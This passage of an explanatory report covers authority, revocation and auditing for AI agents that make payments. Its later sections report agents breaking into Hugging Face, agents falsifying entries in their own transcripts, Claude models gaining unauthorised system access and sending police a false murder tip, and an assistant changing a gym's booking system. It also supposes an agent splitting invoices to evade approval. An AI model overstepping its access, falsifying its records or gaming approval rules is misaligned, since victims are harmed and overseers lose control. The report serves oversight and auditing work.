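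VERA determines which agents keep access, but not whose money they may spend. After the finance officer's withdrawal, the repairs helper should be able to pay only under the parks grant and its limits. Pidlisnyi's rule is compatible with this because it cancels grants, so a separate parks grant would survive.

### Payments already under way

VERA leaves delivery of the withdrawal to other systems. Two of its authors tested delivery with another colleague. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, split it into six stages:

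1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. It queues a notice.
3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway applies it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

In one experiment, two receivers each passed notices to four gateways. When the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways, 112 of 225 later calls still took effect, although that receiver had acknowledged and stored the withdrawal. The proportion reflects the experiment's design, since the blocked gateways handled those 112 calls. No later calls took effect when the connection worked. The city should therefore record a withdrawal as complete only after every gateway has confirmed it and the bank statement shows no later payments.

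Some payments will be under way when the notice arrives. The Decentralized Identity Foundation accepts in its draft that a race between a request and a withdrawal is unavoidable. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual ways of stopping an agent don't end the race. A controller might cancel the task, revoke the token and see the agent's process exit, but a message already in a queue could still trigger a payment.

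One proposal is to retire the authority at one recorded moment and then place a barrier at each service that can carry out actions. Each service accounts for everything it accepted before its barrier and rejects later requests under the old authority. The services also reconcile messages sent between them, because a message in transit is on neither service's list of pending work. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. The procedure gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, none of which used real service providers. If a bank offers no way to confirm a payment's status or block late instructions, the procedure cannot give a firm answer.

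For the city, a withdrawal logged at 09:00:00 might reach the gateway at 09:00:40:

| Payment | Record |
|---|---|
| Sent to the bank at 08:59:50, confirmed at 09:00:05 | Sent before withdrawal |
| Allowed at 08:59:55, still queued at 09:00:40 | Stopped by withdrawal |
| Sent at 09:00:20, confirmed at 09:00:25 | Sent after withdrawal, before the gateway applied it |
| Sent at 09:00:35, no reply | Indeterminate until the bank answers |

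Under Nelson's draft, the withdrawal takes effect at the time recorded in the log, so the third payment was unauthorised even though the gateway had not been notified of the withdrawal. The receipt should contain both times. Nelson also requires software to finish harmless actions in progress, such as reading a file, and abort the rest. Aborting does nothing once the bank has the instruction, so the city would have to ask the bank to recall the payment.

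Nelson recommends that gateways poll for withdrawals every 60 seconds. A gateway that has received nothing for 300 seconds after a withdrawal appears in the log should become more cautious, but it may be unable to detect that it missed one. A signed "no new withdrawals" message every minute would fix this, because a missing message would reveal the fault.

### An officer who cannot supervise

Withdrawal assumes that someone is able to withdraw. If the officer is unconscious in hospital, the staff directory still lists them as in post and the grant remains valid. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft argues that systems should check "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind a grant can still authorise, redirect or stop the agent at the moment it acts. The draft defines five states:

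| State | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | Take only actions that the person approved in advance for this state; new instructions wait |
| Unresponsive | Act under a designated fiduciary, someone trusted to decide for the person |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under a legal arrangement such as guardianship, guided by the person's earlier wishes |

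The person would set out their wishes for each state in advance. The system would infer the current state from signs such as presence, response times and changes in behaviour, and record each transition. The argument is strongest for individuals. An agent that pays an elderly person's bills may run for years after the person stops understanding what it does, and a decline in capacity may never produce an event that triggers a withdrawal.

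But a wrong inference about a person's state could take away a capable person's control of their own money. Making the inference also requires monitoring that many people would resent, and a fraudster could block someone's messages to make them appear unresponsive. The draft does not specify who has the authority to determine a person's state.

A city has a simpler solution because it can appoint a deputy. If the finance officer is on leave or leaves an approval request unanswered for two working days, the system could suspend the grant and alert the deputy without having to assess the officer's health. The deputy would then sign a separate grant if the post allows it.

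### Agents that run for months

An agent that works every day for a year needs authority when nobody is logged in. Kaul and colleagues handle this in AgentBound with two levels of delegation. The owner signs a standing delegation that fixes the agent's identity, widest scope, schedule and end date. This only lets the system issue a short-lived permission for each cycle of work, under the owner's latest rules. The agent cannot act on the standing delegation directly. Withdrawing it prevents the next cycle, but a permission already issued may last until it expires.

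Refreshing the rules doesn't establish that anyone still wants the work done. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft makes the same point about tokens. Renewing a token overnight doesn't mean that the person who set the task the previous morning has approved it again. Before each renewal, the city could also require that the officer is still in post, that the task is still open and that the officer has reviewed the agent's work in the past month.

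Even with those checks, standing delegation suits reading invoices and preparing payment lists better than making payments, because a year-long grant at $40,000 a month would authorize $480,000 with a single signature.

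## Auditing an action afterwards

By the time an auditor examines a payment, the grant it was made under may have expired, and the officer who signed the grant may have left. In April 2027, the city's external auditor reviews the payments the agent made under grant 17. One of them, which nobody approved, is a $3,400 payment to an electrical contractor on Friday 20 November 2026.

### The procedure

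1. Find the action in the receiving system. For a payment, this is the bank statement. Note the date, amount, account and reference.
2. Match it to its action receipt and compare the details.
3. Follow the authority identifier on the receipt to the grant, and recompute the identifier from the grant's text.
4. Verify the signatures on both records against the city's own list of keys, and compare the log with the hashes that the outside witness stored.
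5. Confirm that the officer held the post and could delegate this power on that day, and that the grant was in force with enough money left.
6. Establish which policy was in force, and re-run the decision under it.
7. Look for missing entries, such as bank payments without receipts, gaps in the receipt numbers, or a long period without refusals.

The auditor begins with the bank statement because it also lists payments that bypassed the gateway.

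The auditor needs records as they stood on 20 November to confirm the finance officer's power. The officer left on 1 December, so the staff directory now lists someone else in the post. The city must be able to produce the earlier directory entry, the council's resolution and the record of which key belonged to the officer on 20 November.

The auditor should take the policy version from the city's signed and dated policies. The receipt shows the version the software used, so re-running the decision under that version only tests whether the software followed its own rules.

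### The $3,400 payment

| Check | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Bank statement | $3,400 to the electrical contractor on 20 November, reference 75 |
| Action receipt | Receipt 75 has the same amount and account, the result "ALLOW", no approval, and policy 7 |
| Grant | The identifier leads to grant 17, which allows up to $5,000 per payment to approved suppliers |
| Signatures and log | All valid |
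| Officer and grant | The officer was in post, the grant was in force, and November's total was below $40,000 |
| Decision | Policy 7 gives "allow", and policy 8 gives "ask a person" |
| Missing entries | None |

Policy 8 took effect on 15 November and requires approval above $3,000, so the payment broke the city's rules. Only the decision check shows this. An auditor who stopped after checking the signatures would have passed the payment, and so would one who re-ran the decision under the policy on the receipt.

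The auditor next finds out why the software used policy 7, since receipt 73, from the same morning, lists policy 8. The decision log shows that different copies of the decision point handled the two payments. One copy had rejected the policy 8 file because it failed a signature check, and had kept using policy 7. That copy reported the failure, but nobody read the report. The auditor then searches for every receipt since 15 November that contains policy 7's hash and finds four more, all for less than $3,000, so only one payment went out without a required approval.

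The audit report should state separately that the payment was within the grant, that it lacked an approval policy 8 required, and that the approval was missing because an update failed and the city's staff overlooked the failure. The agent did nothing wrong, since it requested authorization and the decision point granted it. If the officer would have approved the payment, a signed statement can record that, but it must carry the date of signing and does not replace the missing approval.

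The auditor can repeat the decision because the decision point gives the same answer to the same inputs, but repeating the agent's behaviour is much harder. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a May workshop, reports that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce. The only evidence of why the agent chose to pay this invoice on that day is what the city saved at the time.

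### What the records cannot settle

A complete set of records does not show whether the payment was wise. The records would be the same even if another firm would have done the contractor's $3,400 job for $2,000.

Logs are weak evidence of whether anybody wanted the action. In August, ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system so that its user could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. It had done what the user asked, but in a way the user had not approved. Even with a perfect log of each step, somebody would still have to decide whether "book me a class" authorised those steps.

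The records also can't show whether the policy was good. They establish who adopted policy 8 and when, but not whether its $3,000 threshold is too low or too high. The auditor can collect evidence on this, for example by counting how many of the extra approval requests the officer refused.

Finally, the records don't determine who pays. If the electrician disappeared with the money without doing the work, the receipts would help establish that the update failed and that someone ignored the warning. But whether the city or its software supplier bears the loss would depend on their contract and the law about attributing an agent's acts to the people behind it.

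### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases that an AI agent makes for a shopper, and its designers planned for disputes. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines four linked records:

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | The agent may buy this basket of goods |
| Checkout receipt | The merchant accepted or rejected that mandate |
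| Payment mandate | The agent may pay for this basket |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor accepted or rejected that mandate |

The merchant signs the basket, and both mandates contain its hash, so nobody can attach a payment mandate to different goods without detection. If the shopper is present, they approve the exact basket on a screen whose software must not involve a language model. If the shopper is absent, they sign "open" mandates beforehand, which work like grants and contain limits and the agent's public key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one basket, and the merchant and the payment companies check it against the limits.

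In a dispute, the checker verifies the checkout mandate, recomputes the hash of the basket, confirms that the payment mandate is for the same basket, and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the records can serve as evidence of what the shopper and each company saw. AP2 aims to give payment networks "supporting evidence" for establishing accountability and liability. The specification does not cover how to resolve the dispute or how long to keep the records. Payment companies don't receive the checkout mandate automatically and must get it from the agent or the merchant, and the merchant is usually a party to the dispute.

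AP2 evidence would not have exposed the fault in the city's $3,400 payment. The version number in each mandate identifies the record format, not the payer's policy. If the officer's open mandate allowed $5,000 per payment, every check would pass. The officer could add the approval threshold to the mandate, but would then have to sign a new mandate whenever the policy changed.

Aashis Luitel makes a more general criticism in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August 2026). Luitel imagines a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer's records show an order through the customer's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the task. The purchase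 goes through because the customer authorised the agent weeks earlier, and the retailer sees a valid access token but not the instruction, which never leaves the agent's provider.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can check, such as a 15-minute search with no purchase. The customer would approve these limits before the agent starts, and the provider would sign a record tying them to the customer's account, the agent and the task. Systems would check each action against the limits, link their records of the transaction, and store those records in a form that reveals later changes.

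The criticism applies most clearly to shops that accept ordinary access tokens. A shop that enforced AP2 would reject the order if the customer had signed no mandate. But if the customer had signed an open mandate last week for clothes under $30, the AP2 records would support the purchase and would not include today's instruction not to buy. Even with Luitel's remedy, someone would still have to decide who refunds the customer.

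Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill does not expressly require evidence that links different companies' systems.

### Actions that carry a proof

An audit finds a bad payment after the money has gone. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a proof to an action before the receiving system accepts it. The proof would show that the action satisfies a formal policy, and the receiving system could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its work.

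The method turns a rule into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A comparison such as "at most 3,000" gives 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't. Written this way, the grant's $5,000 ceiling and policy 8's approval rule become:

v = r(amount ≤ 5,000) + r(amount ≤ 3,000) × (approved − 1)²

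Here r is the result of a comparison, and "approved" is 1 if the officer approved the payment and 0 otherwise.

| Payment | v | Can the agent prove that v = 0? |
|---|---|---|
| $2,600, not approved | 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | Yes |
| $3,400, not approved | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | No |
| $3,400, approved | 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 | Yes |
| $5,200, approved | 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 | No |

Under policy 7, the second comparison uses 4,500, so v is 0 for the unapproved $3,400 payment and the agent could attach a valid proof to it. Gabbay's certificate includes a policy identifier, so a bank that accepted only policy 8 would have stopped the payment. The city would then have to keep the bank's record of the city's policy up to date as well as its own.

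Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate proves only the formal claim. It does not prove that the policy was well chosen or that the software translating it into arithmetic is free of bugs. The private inputs are another weak point, because the proof shows only that some set of inputs satisfies the rule. If "approved" is a private input, a dishonest prover can set it to 1. To prevent this, the arithmetic would also have to verify the officer's signature, which considerably increases the computation needed to produce the proof.

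Gabbay does not measure that overhead and lists benchmarking as future work. The zero-knowledge prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández produced proofs quickly enough for the city, though only for a very small policy. The human work is probably the larger burden, because someone has to write each policy as logic, have it reviewed, test the translation, and repeat much of this when the policy changes. For the city, a signed permission tied to one exact payment gives the bank most of the same protection. Proofs are more attractive when the recipient does not trust the sender and the sender cannot show it the underlying data.

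### What investigators could reconstruct in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes rebuilding the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used AI agents to read the log, identify which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity, and finished in hours instead of days. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to get through the log. The company first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines.

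Hugging Face's log recorded what the attacker did, but the company still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July. An attacker will not supply an authority identifier, but a service that requires one can still refuse requests without it.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later Hugging Face timeline that covers 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face recovered what it could of the agents' actions from their logs on an outside server, and matched these with its own platform logs.

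Investigators for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, worked from OpenAI's side. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. To test whether the set of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

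This is the same test as matching receipts to a bank statement, but on a sample instead of the full list. If 3% of the messages had no transcript, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in 20. The city has only about 120 payments a quarter, so it can check every one.

The transcripts had other weaknesses that a city's records should avoid:

- They had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
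- About 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command when another had run. Those the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases.
- The volume forced the investigators to rely on AI for much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

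Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. Other incidents came to light much later:

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model accessed an outside organisation's system during a security test | January | Anthropic found it in August |
| AI agents tried to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, an outside research lab, reported it to the government on 28 September |
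| A Claude model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in October |

The January case shows how a search can miss an incident that is in the records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past security tests and announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. That review covered about 141,000 transcripts, but SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that it overlooked a separate batch. Finding all four incidents required a scan of about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An auditor can make the same mistake by searching only the folder where payments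 are supposed to be.

In the Canadian case, the attempts apparently failed. KSAT's *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Transluce saw similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. The website's records were not enough to establish whose agents made the attempts.

In the Philadelphia case, a model submitted a false murder tip to police while generating and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. To decide whether the model broke its instructions, an auditor with a complete record would still have to judge whether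 a false tip counts as "destructive". The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, and they called the delay in notifying them "unacceptable".

Missing records do not fully explain any of these delays. The laboratories had transcripts but had not searched them for this kind of behaviour. The city had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the decision point reported the failed policy update on 15 November. A daily check that every copy of the decision point was running the current policy would have caught the failure five days before the $3,400 payment.

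### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices are voluntary and build on NIST's existing guide to cybersecurity incidents.

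The agencies define a new category, the "SI control incident" ("SI" is the government's new term for AI). According to the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. These rules may be explicit or implicit. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

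An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If an outsider plants text in an invoice and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. The same applies when the action comes from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information.

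| Event at the city | Classification |
|---|---|
| Unprompted, the agent splits a $9,000 invoice into two payments to avoid the approval rule | Control incident, if the city considers it significant |
| The agent tries this and the decision point stops it | Possibly a near-miss |
| Hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to pay a fraudster | Cybersecurity incident |
| A failed update lets the agent pay $3,400 without approval | Neither, because the agent followed the answer it received |

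The exclusion makes practical sense. After an attack, investigators need to find the attacker and close the way in. If an agent departed from its task unprompted, other copies of the same model may be doing the same, and the practices advise investigating and pausing similar agents.

But the classification depends on a cause that investigators may not know at first. A payment to an unfamiliar account looks the same on the bank statement whether the agent obeyed planted text or made its own mistake. To tell the two apart, the city would have to keep the invoices exactly as they arrived, along with everything else the agent read. Messages between agents complicate the classification further. Wijk and colleagues note that agents in the July incident received assignments from other agents and may have taken them as instructions. Because the definition covers "one or more" agents, a group whose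 members mislead one another can still count. It is less clear how to classify an agent that follows a stranger's agent's request when the request has no obvious hostile purpose.

The practices on evidence are useful whatever the cause. Operators should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot access and that let investigators reconstruct what each agent did, including actions that a control rejected. People should verify key facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different family than the one investigated. Using a different family would address METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. Before restarting an agent, the operator should confirm that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The city could do this by sending the $3,400 request to both copies of its decision point and checking that each asks for approval.

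The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though others can use them. They advise telling anyone whose systems an agent compromised, but they are voluntary and create no duty to do so. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that they leave victims dangerously exposed. Further guidance may fit the city's situation better. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main incident guide, possibly with a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and is considering new advice on logs and forensic evidence.
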